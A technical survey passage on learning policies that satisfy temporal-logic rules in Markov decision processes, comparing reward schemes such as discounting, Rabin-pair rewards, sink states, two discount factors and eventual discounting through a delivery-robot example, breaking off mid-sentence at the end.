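Verification tools had a related problem even with known probabilities. A natural method computes a lower bound that rises from 0 and an upper bound that falls from 1, and stops when they are close. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of two states in an end component whose true probability is 0.5 but whose upper bounds stay at 1 forever. The agent can always stay inside the component, so each state's bound of 1 keeps the other's at 1. Collapsing each end component into a single state, and keeping only the actions that leave it, fixes this. For the robot, this removes "wait" at the door. *Learning Algorithms for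 Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) adds that until about a decade earlier, popular tools computed only the lower bound and could stop while still far from the right answer.

### Learning the undiscounted probability

Three papers from 2026 present methods for learning the undiscounted probability from samples. Palasamudram and colleagues estimate a model of the environment in stages. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 2^−k, and it sets the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure to 2^−k. It simulates the environment, collapses the end components it has found, computes upper and lower bounds, and outputs a policy.

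The assumption about the smallest probability eventually holds, and from then on each stage's policy is near-optimal with high probability. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Under the theorem, the policy is therefore optimal at every stage from some point on.

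The learner does not detect when it has reached that stage, and the proven lower bound on the gap is tiny. For three states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the permitted error gets that small only at stage 58. In experiments on nine standard verification benchmarks, with some practical adjustments to the algorithm, the policy settled much sooner, at a median of stage 2. On one of them, a model of the dining philosophers problem, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16, long after the policy was right.

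Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, avoid building a model. Their algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning with no discount and with values fixed at 1 for the goal and 0 for every other terminal state. It requires that no end component contain a non-terminal state, so every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Let T_s be the longest expected time to termination from s under any policy. If we divide the error at each state by T_s, one exact Bellman update shrinks the largest such error by a factor of at most

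$$\beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\max_s T_s} < 1 .$$

The time to termination thus serves as a discount factor without changing the values, and the learner does not need to know it. Chang and Bansal prove that the estimates converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the learner keeps trying every action. The policy that picks the action with the best estimate eventually becomes exactly optimal. This optimality also depends on the assumption, because at the robot's door even the correct values tie at 0.9, and a robot that breaks the tie by waiting never arrives.

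Quasar and the staged algorithm were compared on the same nine benchmarks, with 36 hours for each run. A version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards converged on all nine, while the staged algorithm brought its error below 0.01 and kept it there on only two. On one benchmark, Quasar needed 7 samples and the staged algorithm needed 930 million.

These figures overstate the difference. On six benchmarks the correct value is 1, and a single backward pass from the goal sets every estimate along the path to 1. On a seventh the correct value is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 is already close enough. The correct values for the other two are near one half, and Quasar needed about ten thousand samples for one and ten million for the other. Both of these benchmarks contain end components, which Chang and Bansal collapsed beforehand. For the staged algorithm, they report the error of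 the midpoint between its bounds, and this error can be large even when the algorithm's policy is already optimal.

Xuan and Wang's policy iteration algorithm handles end components without collapsing them. It evaluates one policy at a time and uses a discounted value only to find the states from which that policy never reaches the goal. It fixes those states at 0, computes undiscounted values for the rest, and changes an action only if another is strictly better. If the robot's current policy is to wait, the door's discounted value is 0, so the algorithm fixes the door at 0. Returning then has a higher value, 0.9, so the robot switches. In the next round, waiting also has a value of 0.9, which is not strictly better, so the robot keeps returning.

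Xuan and Wang prove that this procedure stops at an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. They assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and a cut-off, below which values count as zero, that is smaller than every positive discounted value. The right cut-off depends on the unknown environment. With γ = 0.99 and a cut-off of 0.001, the algorithm would treat a 688-step route that is sure to succeed as if it had no chance of success.

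All three algorithms maximise the probability of success and do not optimise a separate reward. A constrained learner can use them to determine whether any policy can reach the threshold q.

### Time-outs and finite traces

Training episodes have to stop, and how the last step is treated can change the constraint. If the learner counts an unfinished episode as a failure, the constraint becomes "deliver within H steps". Brázdil and colleagues' 2014 paper adds a step counter to the state and treats every non-goal state as a failure once the counter reaches H. This multiplies the number of states by H + 1, but an ordinary cost with a budget of 1 − q then enforces the constraint exactly, as with the charging deadline. Waiting is also no longer a problem, because it uses up the remaining steps. Without the counter, the same state would have different chances of success early and late in the episode,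 so no single value would be right for it.

A learner can also cut an episode short without counting it as a failure. Chang and Bansal do this, and update the last step like any other, using the current estimate for the next state. The rule is still F d, but the cut-off then gives no evidence against waiting, so it would not correct the false value at the door.

The two routes show how the versions differ:

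| Version of the constraint | Corridor | Shortcut | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1 | 0.8 | Probability of ever delivering |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.761 | Probability of delivering before a random shutdown, with a 1% chance at each step |
| Failure after 40 steps | 0 | 0.8 | Probability of delivering within 40 steps |
| Failure after 100 steps | 1 | 0.8 | Probability of delivering within 100 steps |

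Other researchers define the rule itself over finite sequences. Formulas in the logic LTLf use the operators of LTL but are evaluated when a run ends, and Palasamudram and colleagues note that LTLf goals also reduce to reaching a set of states. *Exploiting Hybrid Policy in Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Manipulation* (2024) likewise interprets co-safe formulas over finite sequences. The meaning of F d stays the same if the episode continues until the robot delivers. If the episode has a time limit, the rule again includes a deadline.

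Other rules change more over a finite sequence. G ¬w ∧ F d requires the robot to deliver and to stay dry until the end, so if the episode ends at the delivery, the robot may get wet afterwards. G F c depends only on the last step, as in a monitor's provisional verdict, so a robot that stays away from its charger until the last step satisfies the rule if it is there when the episode ends.

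## How can infinitely many visits be turned into a discounted reward?

For F d, we can give the reward at the first delivery, but the charger rule G F c has no single step at which to give it. We can instead give a reward of 1 for every visit to an accepting state, discounted in the usual way. The discounted sum is always finite, and every further visit increases it. The sum also grows when the visits come closer together, even though their spacing doesn't affect whether the robot satisfies the rule.

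### Frequent visits can outweigh certain ones

In their 2023 paper, Voloshin and colleagues show how this misleads a learner. Adapted to the robot, their example has two chargers. Action A always gets the robot to a charger that needs a step to cool down after each use, so the robot charges at every second step forever. Action B leads to a charger where the robot can charge at every step, but the trip succeeds only with probability α and otherwise ends in the wet zone. If we ignore the first step, which delays both equally, the scores are

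$$A:\; 1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad B:\; \alpha\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher score exactly when α > 1/(1 + γ). With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, A scores about 50 and B scores 90. The learner therefore chooses B, which has a one in ten chance of breaking the rule, even though A is certain to satisfy it.

Voloshin and colleagues state that the learner chooses B for any γ once α is between 1/2 and 1, but their formula gives this only for γ above (1 − α)/α, which is about 0.11 for α = 0.9 and 0.67 for α = 0.6. The scheme still fails after this correction, because for every positive γ there is some α below 1 at which the learner makes the wrong choice. A very small γ would also make the learner ignore nearly everything more than a few steps away.

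For the delivery rule, a γ close enough to 1 made the learner choose the reliable corridor. Here, raising γ makes the problem worse by widening the range of α for which B wins. As γ tends to 1, the learner ends up comparing average reward per step, which is 1/2 for A and α for B.

### Rewards from Rabin pairs

In 2014, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues became the first to derive such rewards from an automaton. They used a Rabin condition and proposed a separate reward function for each Rabin pair. The agent loses R₋ for a transition in the set it may use only finitely often, gains R₊ for one in the set it must use infinitely often, and gets 0 otherwise. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the discounted reward does so too, provided the ratio R₋/R₊ is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to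 1.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) refuted this with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells are parking places with different labels, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The rule is to park for good in either parking place and never enter the forbidden cell. In each cell the agent can rest or go. Going moves it along the row with probability p and along the column with probability 1 − p. Going once takes the agent to a parking place, so resting from then on is certain to satisfy the rule.

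The automaton has one Rabin pair for each parking place, so each reward function favours only one of them. Take p = 1/2 and the reward for the first place. If the agent lands in the other one, resting there brings no positive reward. It does better to go again, which takes it back to the start or into the forbidden cell with equal probability. Its chance x of ever parking in the first place satisfies

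$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\tfrac23 .$$

The other pair gives the same result by symmetry. For general p, the two chances are 1/(2 − p) and 1/(1 + p). The designer cannot choose the right pair in advance, because it depends on where the agent lands.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids this problem because the agent sees which parking place it has reached before taking the jump that commits it to staying there. The Büchi condition also has no transitions to penalise. However, the frequency problem remains, as another example from Hahn and colleagues shows. The rule in that example is to avoid one cell and keep visiting others, which needs only a deterministic Büchi automaton. One action satisfies the rule with certainty, but a riskier action leads to more frequent accepting transitions and has the higher average reward when it succeeds more than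 half the time.

### A moving set of accepting states

Earlier in 2018, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had already based a reward on limit-deterministic automata. Their automata can have several accepting sets, F₁ to F_f, and a run has to visit every one of them infinitely often. For a robot that must keep charging and keep delivering, G F c ∧ G F d, one set records charger visits and the other deliveries. The learner keeps an *accepting frontier*, the set of accepting states that it still has to visit in the current round:

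1. At the start, the frontier contains all the accepting sets.
2. After each step, the agent earns a fixed positive reward if the new automaton state is in the frontier, and 0 otherwise.
3. If the new state belongs to F_j, the learner removes F_j from the frontier. If only F_j was left, it refills the frontier with all the accepting sets except F_j.

A robot that sits at its charger therefore earns one reward and then nothing until it delivers. The last step, taken literally, fails when there is only one accepting set. The learner removes that set after the first visit and adds nothing back to the frontier, so the robot would earn a single reward for G F c and have no reason to return. According to the accompanying explanation, the frontier resets once the agent has visited every set, which would restore the reward and, with one set, make the method the same as the naive scheme.

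Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the optimal policy under this reward maximises the probability of satisfying the rule, because satisfying it is the only source of reward. But they discount every step by the same factor, so how often the rewards arrive also matters. Suppose one loop through charger and door is certain to last and earns a reward every ten steps, while a quicker loop earns one every five steps but has only a 60% chance of lasting. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.12 per step, so a learner with γ close to 1 chooses the quicker loop. Xuan and colleagues class the scheme as technically flawed. Hahn, Perez and colleagues also called a constant discount factor "not technically correct" in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), but added that it usually works and gives good results in practice. That is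 plausible where the loop most likely to last is also among the quickest.

Another difficulty is that the frontier makes the reward for reaching the charger depend on whether the robot has delivered since its last charge, which the product state may not record. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the automaton so that its state records earlier visits to the accepting sets. They show that their method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1. The extended state determines the reward, but if the same discount factor applies at every step, discounting still favors frequent visits.

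### A random exit to a rewarded sink

Hahn and colleagues' own fix, from 2018, made the score independent of how frequently the run takes accepting transitions. It adds a sink state to the product MDP and uses a parameter ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it moves with probability 1 − ζ to the sink, where it earns a reward of 1 and ends. With probability ζ it continues as before. There are no other rewards and no discount.

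The expected reward of a policy is then its probability of reaching the sink. The probability that a run misses the sink on n accepting visits in a row is ζⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. A run that satisfies the rule therefore reaches the sink with probability 1, however long the gaps between visits. In the two-charger example, the expected reward is 1 for A and α for B, whatever the value of ζ.

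Some runs that break the rule also reach the sink, because they make a few accepting visits before the visits stop. For a stationary policy π, let a_π be the satisfaction probability, p_π(ζ) the probability of reaching the sink, and f_π the expected number of accepting visits before the run settles into its final end component. Hahn and colleagues prove that

$$a_\pi \;\le\; p_\pi(\zeta) \;\le\; a_\pi + (1-\zeta)\,f_\pi .$$

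As ζ tends to 1, the score tends to the satisfaction probability. A finite product has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so when ζ is above some threshold below 1, every policy with the highest score also has the highest satisfaction probability. This holds whenever (1 − ζ) f_max < δ, where f_max is the largest f_π and δ is the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Both depend on transition probabilities the learner does not know.

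The delivery robot shows how far off the score can be. Suppose that returning from the door to the charger now fails only once in a thousand trips. A robot that shuttles between them forever still satisfies G F c with probability 0, but it now charges 999 times on average before it gets stuck. With ζ = 0.99, its chance x of reaching the sink satisfies

$$x = 0.999\,(0.01 + 0.99\,x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x\approx 0.909 .$$

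If the designer constrains this score to be at least 0.9, endless shuttling is admissible. It also earns the most delivery reward, so a constrained learner has an incentive to choose it even though it is certain to break the rule. Raising ζ to 0.9999 lowers the score to about 0.09 and excludes the policy, but with that same ζ the score would be 0.909 again if the trip failed only once in 100,000 times. Because the score never falls below the satisfaction probability, constraining it can only be too loose, whereas discounting made the constraint for the delivery rule too strict.

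If some policy satisfies the rule with certainty, then in theory ζ does not have to meet a threshold. Any ζ between 0 and 1 identifies the right policies, because a policy reaches the sink with probability 1 only if it has no chance of ending in a component without accepting visits. In practice, a learner working from samples may not be able to tell a probability of 1 from one slightly below it.

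Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model with two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but leads to a component without any, so its true probability of satisfying the rule is 0. The other has no accepting transitions until it reaches an accepting component, so its true probability is 1. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. At low values, the learner's estimates for the two chains were equal and it chose between them at random, satisfying the rule half the time. At higher values, it switched abruptly to the right chain. Its estimate for the wrong chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. With 20 accepting transitions, the wrong chain's exact score at ζ = 0.5 would be within a millionth of 1.

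When ζ is high, a run makes many accepting visits before it receives any reward. The average is 1/(1 − ζ), or 10,000 visits at ζ = 0.9999. Hahn and colleagues (2020) derived two equivalent rewards that arrive sooner. One keeps the sink but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition. Each such transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can enter the sink only once, so the expected total is p_π(ζ)/(1 − ζ), which ranks all policies in the same order as p_π(ζ). The total varies a great deal from run to run.

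The other version drops the sink and multiplies the value of later rewards by ζ at each accepting visit. A run with n accepting visits then earns

$$1+\zeta+\dots+\zeta^{n-1}=\frac{1-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta},$$

and the expected value is again p_π(ζ)/(1 − ζ). This reduces the variation, but the learning software has to support a discount that depends on the state. Voloshin and colleagues later studied the same rule under the name *eventual discounting*.

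None of these versions removes the difficulties of learning without a discount. The sink turns G F c into a reachability goal, so Q-learning can still overvalue waiting at the door, as it did for F c. Even when the values are correct, a good action and a bad one can tie. If the agent can choose between an accepting loop and a non-accepting one in the same state, both have a value of 1, because taking the non-accepting loop once doesn't prevent the agent from taking the accepting one later. Hahn and colleagues therefore have the agent pick at random among the actions with the highest value, which makes it take the accepting loop again and again.

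### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, kept a discount at every step, so that Q-learning has a unique solution to converge to, but made it much weaker between accepting visits. Their scheme has two factors, γ_B < γ < 1:

- In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B, and later rewards shrink by the factor γ_B.
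- In any other state, it earns nothing, and later rewards shrink by the factor γ.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the factors of all the states before it. A run that visits an accepting state at every step earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. If it visits one only at every n-th step, starting now, it earns

$$v_n=\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{\,n-1}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\dfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}} .$$

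With equal factors, this is close to 1/n, which is the naive scheme's preference for frequent visits. To bring it close to 1 for every n, the fraction in the denominator has to vanish. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore make γ_B a function of γ with

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1^-}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B(\gamma)}=0 .$$

Both factors tend to 1, but γ must do so faster than γ_B, as it does when γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ). Under this condition, the value of every state under a stationary policy provably tends to the satisfaction probability from that state. As with the sink, once γ exceeds some threshold, the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability.

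Two errors have to be small before this happens. Long gaps between visits lower the value of runs that satisfy the rule, an error controlled by γ. Accepting visits before a failure raise the value of runs that break the rule, and γ_B controls this error. In the proof, the sum of the two errors must be less than half the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. The right factors therefore depend on quantities that are unknown before learning, namely that difference, how long the agent takes to return to accepting states, and how long it takes to settle into a final component.

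Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. The table shows the robot's scores with these values, with the naive scheme at γ = 0.99, and with the sink at ζ = 0.99. The naive scheme's scores are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale as the others. All the scores leave out the delay before the first visit.

| Behaviour under G F c | Satisfaction probability | Naive reward | Sink | Two factors |
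|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to charge at every second step | 1 | 0.503 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Certain to charge at every thousandth step | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.504 |
| Reaches a charger with probability 0.9, then charges at every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shuttles forever, with one return in a thousand failing | 0 | 0.478 | 0.909 | 0.908 |

The two-factor scheme corrects the original counterexample, but only because the gaps there are short. If the safe charger were available less often than once every 113 steps, the learner would again prefer the risky one. The shuttling robot scores almost the same as it does with the sink, since its gaps are short and nearly all the error comes from visits before the failure. The two-factor score can therefore be too strict a constraint for one policy and too loose for another.

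These values worked on Bozkurt and colleagues' own test problems, two small grids where the robot slips sideways 20% of the time. In the first, whose product had 80 states, the robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy avoided the shortest route, which has a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and took a detour that succeeds with probability 1. In the second, whose product had 940 states, the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. It learned the intended rounds.

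The sink scheme and the two-factor scheme are closely related. Hahn and colleagues showed in 2020 that their version without the sink, combined with a learner that discounts every step by γ, is equivalent to Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with γ_B = ζγ. ζ then makes the reward follow the rule, and γ makes the learning updates converge. *Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a tool that offers several such schemes, and reports that for all but one of them, a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. For the sink and two-factor schemes, this still requires parameters above the unknown thresholds.

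### Setting the larger factor to 1

Long gaps cause an error only when γ is below 1, so several later researchers set γ = 1 and kept γ_B below 1. The Bellman equation then has false solutions again, such as one that gives a dead loop a positive value. In 2024, Xuan and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the true value function is the only solution that assigns 0 to every state in a final component without accepting states. When the environment is unknown, a learner cannot identify these states.

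Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, found that starting every estimate at 0 is enough if the transition probabilities are known. An exact update never raises the estimates in those components, so they stay at 0. Elsewhere, a single update may not reduce the largest error, but a long enough series of updates does, because every remaining state has some chance of reaching an accepting state, where the discount γ_B applies. If ε is the smallest positive transition probability and n′ the number of non-accepting states outside the hopeless components, then n′ + 1 updates shrink the largest error by a factor of at most

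$$1-(1-\gamma_B)\,\varepsilon^{\,n'} .$$

This guarantee can be very weak. With γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and five such states, it ensures a tenfold reduction only after about 140 million updates, although actual convergence may be much faster. The proof also covers only exact evaluation of one fixed policy, not Q-learning, which works from samples and takes the maximum over actions. That combination produced the false value for waiting at the door.

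More recent work has broadened the theory, but the discount factor it requires still depends on the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines a more general reward, which is nonzero only at accepting automaton states and depends on a counter, and proves that maximising it also maximises the satisfaction probability. It lists guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem. Kazemi and colleagues note that the critical discount factor is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown dynamics, and that many algorithms become less stable as the factor approaches 1. In their experiments, an average-reward method was more effective than the discounted methods when the agent learned over a single uninterrupted lifetime, but its training time was only competitive with that of the discounted methods when the environment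 reset between episodes.

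## What does eventual discounting promise, and when does the promise fail?

*Eventual discounting*, which Voloshin and colleagues analysed in 2023, gives the agent a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state and multiplies later rewards by γ only at those visits, so the number of steps between visits does not reduce the return.

Voloshin and colleagues proved a bound on how far the highest-return policy's satisfaction probability can fall below the maximum. The bound depends on how often a run can visit accepting states before it fails.

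### What the score measures

A run with N accepting visits, where N may be infinite, earns (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), with γ^∞ counted as 0. Multiplying by 1 − γ and averaging over runs gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$S_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,1-\gamma^{N}\,\big].$$

A run that satisfies the rule contributes exactly 1, while a run that breaks it contributes less, though its contribution grows with N. With γ = 0.99, a failing run contributes 0.10 after 10 visits, 0.63 after 100 and 0.90 after 230.

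The score is also the probability of reaching a random target. Suppose we draw a whole number K before the run starts, with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) for each k ≥ 1. A run with N visits reaches the target K with probability 1 − γ^N. Eventual discounting thus replaces "infinitely many visits" with "at least K visits", where K averages 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. The new condition is a co-safety property, because the K-th visit satisfies it whatever happens afterwards. This lets a learner get a signal from finite experience, but it also means the score can be too high. A run that satisfies G F c reaches every finite target, but a run that violates it can also reach a large target and then never charge again.

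When ζ = γ, the sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues has the same objective. A run reaches the sink with probability E[1 − ζ^N], which equals the score above, and K is the visit at which the run enters the sink. Hahn and colleagues proved the equality for deterministic stationary policies, but the argument here uses only the number of visits, so it also holds for policies that randomise or use memory.

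The learning signals still differ. For a run with 100 visits and γ = 0.99, eventual discounting always gives a normalised return of 0.63, while the sink gives 1 with probability 0.63 and 0 otherwise. Hahn and colleagues compared the two on eleven small models, using Q-learning with an extra discount of 0.99999 per step. They took the fastest of the settings whose estimated values were close to the maximum and used a model checker to test the learned policies. The policies learned with the sink fell more than 1% short of the best satisfaction probability on six models, and those learned with eventual discounting did so on two.

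Eventual discounting does not penalize gaps between visits to accepting states, so it also gives the policy no incentive to reach them sooner. *DeepLTL* (2024) therefore recommends it for settings where satisfaction probability matters more than efficiency. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) uses an ordinary discount instead, because it gave neural networks a better training signal in practice.

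### How far the score can exceed the probability

Let P be a policy's satisfaction probability, and let O be the expected number of accepting visits on the runs that break the rule. If the policy never breaks the rule, set O to 0. Separating the two kinds of run gives

$$S = P + (1-P)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\gamma^{N}\;\big|\;\text{rule broken}\,\big].$$

The last term is never negative, so S is at least P. For an upper limit, we use the fact that e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x for every x. With x = N log(1/γ), where log is the natural logarithm, this gives

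$$1-\gamma^{N} = 1-e^{-N\log(1/\gamma)} \;\le\; N\log(1/\gamma).$$

The average of the right-hand side over failing runs is log(1/γ)·O. Since 1 − P is at most 1,

$$P \;\le\; S \;\le\; P+\log(1/\gamma)\,O .$$

When γ is close to 1, log(1/γ) is almost equal to 1 − γ. The earlier bound for the sink has the same form, but it counts the visits that all runs make before they settle, including runs that go on to satisfy the rule.

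This result about single policies leads to one about the learner's choice. Let π\* have the highest satisfaction probability and π_γ the highest score. Then

$$P_{\pi^*}-P_{\pi_\gamma} = \big(P_{\pi^*}-S_{\pi^*}\big)+\big(S_{\pi^*}-S_{\pi_\gamma}\big)+\big(S_{\pi_\gamma}-P_{\pi_\gamma}\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most 0, because π_γ has the highest score. Voloshin and colleagues bound each of the other two by the largest possible error, which gives

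$$P_{\pi^*}-P_{\pi_\gamma}\;\le\;2\log(1/\gamma)\,\sup_\pi O_\pi .$$

If no policy attains the highest probability, the same argument works for a sequence of policies whose probabilities approach it. The factor 2 is unnecessary because the score never falls below the probability. The first bracket is therefore also at most 0, and the loss is at most log(1/γ) times the value of O for the chosen policy.

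Suppose the designer will accept a loss of 0.05. If sup O is 10, the theorem requires log(1/γ) ≤ 0.0025, or γ of at least about 0.9975. If sup O is 1,000, it requires γ of at least 0.999975, and the average target K rises from 400 visits to 40,000.

A higher γ also slows learning. In a three-state example that Xuan and Wang used in 2024 to test their convergence bound, the run visits an accepting state every second step. After the first few updates, every two exact updates multiply the largest error by γ. At that rate, reducing the error from 1 to 0.05 takes about 2,400 updates with γ = 0.9975 and about 240,000 with γ = 0.999975.

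### A charger that wears out

Suppose the robot must choose permanently between two chargers. It can always reach the old one, but after each charge the contacts break permanently with probability 0.001. The new one never breaks, but the robot reaches it with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets stuck on the way without ever charging. The old charger eventually breaks with probability 1, so choosing it satisfies G F c with probability 0.

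Each charge at the old charger contributes 1 − γ to the score and multiplies the rest by γ, and with probability 0.999 there is another charge. Its score therefore satisfies

$$S=(1-\gamma)+0.999\,\gamma\,S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-0.999\,\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the old charger scores about 0.91. The new charger scores exactly 0.8 for every γ, because its failing runs contain no charges. The learner therefore prefers the old charger until γ exceeds 0.2/0.2008, or about 0.996.

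| γ | Score of the old charger | Upper bound, log(1/γ)·O with O = 1,000 | Charger with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.910 | 10.05 | Old |
| 0.996 | 0.801 | 4.01 | Old, by 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 1.00 | New |
| 0.9999 | 0.091 | 0.100 | New |
| 0.99999 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | New |

The bound is uninformative at γ = 0.99 because no score exceeds 1, but it is nearly exact when it is small. The theorem guarantees the right choice only for γ above 0.9996, where the permitted loss falls below 0.8.

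The γ needed also depends on the alternative. If the robot reached the new charger only 10% of the time, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999.

The old charger, which is the choice at γ = 0.99, lasts for 100 charges with probability 0.999^99, or about 0.91. It is therefore the better choice for a robot that will retire after 100 charges, but the wrong one when the rule is meant to hold forever.

### The score as a constraint

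An error in the score matters to a learner that only maximises the score if it changes which policy ranks highest, but in a constraint it matters whenever it moves a policy across the threshold. If the designer wants P ≥ 0.9 but imposes S ≥ 0.9, the policy of using the old charger passes at γ = 0.99 even though it almost surely breaks the rule. Endless shuttling passed in the same way under the sink scheme.

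The designer could raise the threshold to allow for the error. Jensen's inequality, which Bozkurt and colleagues used to bound the score of failing runs in their two-factor scheme, gives a limit that never exceeds 1:

$$S\;\le\;P+(1-P)\,\big(1-\gamma^{O}\big).$$

If no policy has an O above some number M, then requiring S ≥ q + (1 − q)(1 − γ^M) guarantees that P ≥ q. For q = 0.9, γ = 0.99 and M = 10, the threshold on S is about 0.91. For M = 1,000, it is about 0.999996, which in practice admits only policies that are almost certain to satisfy the rule. Raising γ to 0.9999 while keeping M = 1,000 brings the threshold back to about 0.91.

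The stricter threshold can reject good policies. For example, a policy that satisfies the rule with probability 0.905 and makes no accepting visits on its failing runs scores 0.905, below the threshold of 0.91. More importantly, the designer must know M to calculate the threshold.

### When failing runs can make any number of visits

For deterministic stationary policies in a finite product MDP, such an M always exists. A run that breaks the rule eventually settles in a component without accepting states, so it makes all its accepting visits before then. Every state outside the final components has a path into one of them, so the chance that the run has not yet settled shrinks geometrically, and the expected number of accepting visits is finite. There are finitely many such policies, so one of them has the largest O. Voloshin and colleagues can restrict the supremum to these policies because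 one of them always achieves the highest score.

M depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know, so the learner can only narrow M down slowly from experience. If a charger works 3,000 times without breaking, we can be about 95% confident only that its chance of breaking is below 0.001 per charge. Its average life could still be little more than 1,000 charges.

With randomised policies, there may be no M at all, even in a very small environment. In the three-state example of door, charger and wet zone, suppose the robot stays at the charger with probability 1 − p at each step. Otherwise it goes to the door and waits there forever. For any p above 0, the robot breaks the rule with probability 1, after 1/p visits on average. As p tends to 0, O grows without limit and the score

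$$S=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-(1-p)\,\gamma}$$

tends to 1. At γ = 0.9999, a robot with p = 0.00001 still scores 0.909. A high enough γ excludes the old charger, whose failure rate is fixed. But for every γ below 1 and every threshold below 1, some randomised policy meets the constraint and almost surely breaks the rule.

This is a bigger problem for constrained learning than for maximising the score alone. An agent that also has a separate reward may need to randomise, as the agent with a required target and a bonus target did. The designer then cannot assume that a deterministic policy is best, and that assumption kept O finite. Memory causes the same problem without randomness. A robot that counts to 230 charges and then leaves forever scores 0.90 at γ = 0.99.

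Voloshin and colleagues suggest that O may stay bounded if the set of policies and the transition function are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the transition function is continuous. The example shows that these conditions are not sufficient, because O is unbounded even though the environment is finite and the possible values of p form the closed interval from 0 to 1.

They also note that computers have finite precision and so can represent only finitely many policies. This makes M finite but still too large to be useful. If the program stores the probability of staying as a 32-bit floating-point number, the largest value below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which gives an O of about 17 million. For a loss of at most 0.05, the theorem then requires 1 − γ to be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the same format would round that γ to 1.

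Continuous environments raise a further difficulty. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* points out that a run in one may take infinitely many steps to reach a final component, so the argument for finite products no longer applies. A single policy can then have an infinite O. Imagine a charger whose contacts improve with use, so that they break after the n-th charge with probability 1/(n + 1)². The state has to record how worn-in the contacts are, which takes infinitely many values. The charger breaks after exactly n charges with probability 1/(2n(n + 1)), so

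$$P=1-\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{1}{2n(n+1)}=\frac12, \qquad O=\frac{1}{1-P}\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{n}{2n(n+1)}=\infty .$$

The upper bound based on O is now infinite, but the score at γ = 0.99 is 0.523, only slightly above the true value. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that their proof actually requires a bound on the average of 1 − γ^N over failing runs, and that they use O because it is easier to interpret. For any fixed policy, this average tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, even if O is infinite. The guarantee fails when no single γ works for all the policies the learner might choose.

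Voloshin and colleagues describe the policies behind an infinite supremum as indistinguishable from the best ones "until the heat death of the universe". That description fits extreme cases, but a robot with p = 0.001 abandons its charger after about 1,000 steps, soon enough for an engineer to notice. The researchers suspect the problem is unavoidable for general LTL rules without strong assumptions about the environment. One relaxation they propose is to require the behaviour for a long but finite time.

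### False solutions between visits

So far the score has been exact, but a learner has to estimate it. For a fixed policy, the score V(s) from each state satisfies

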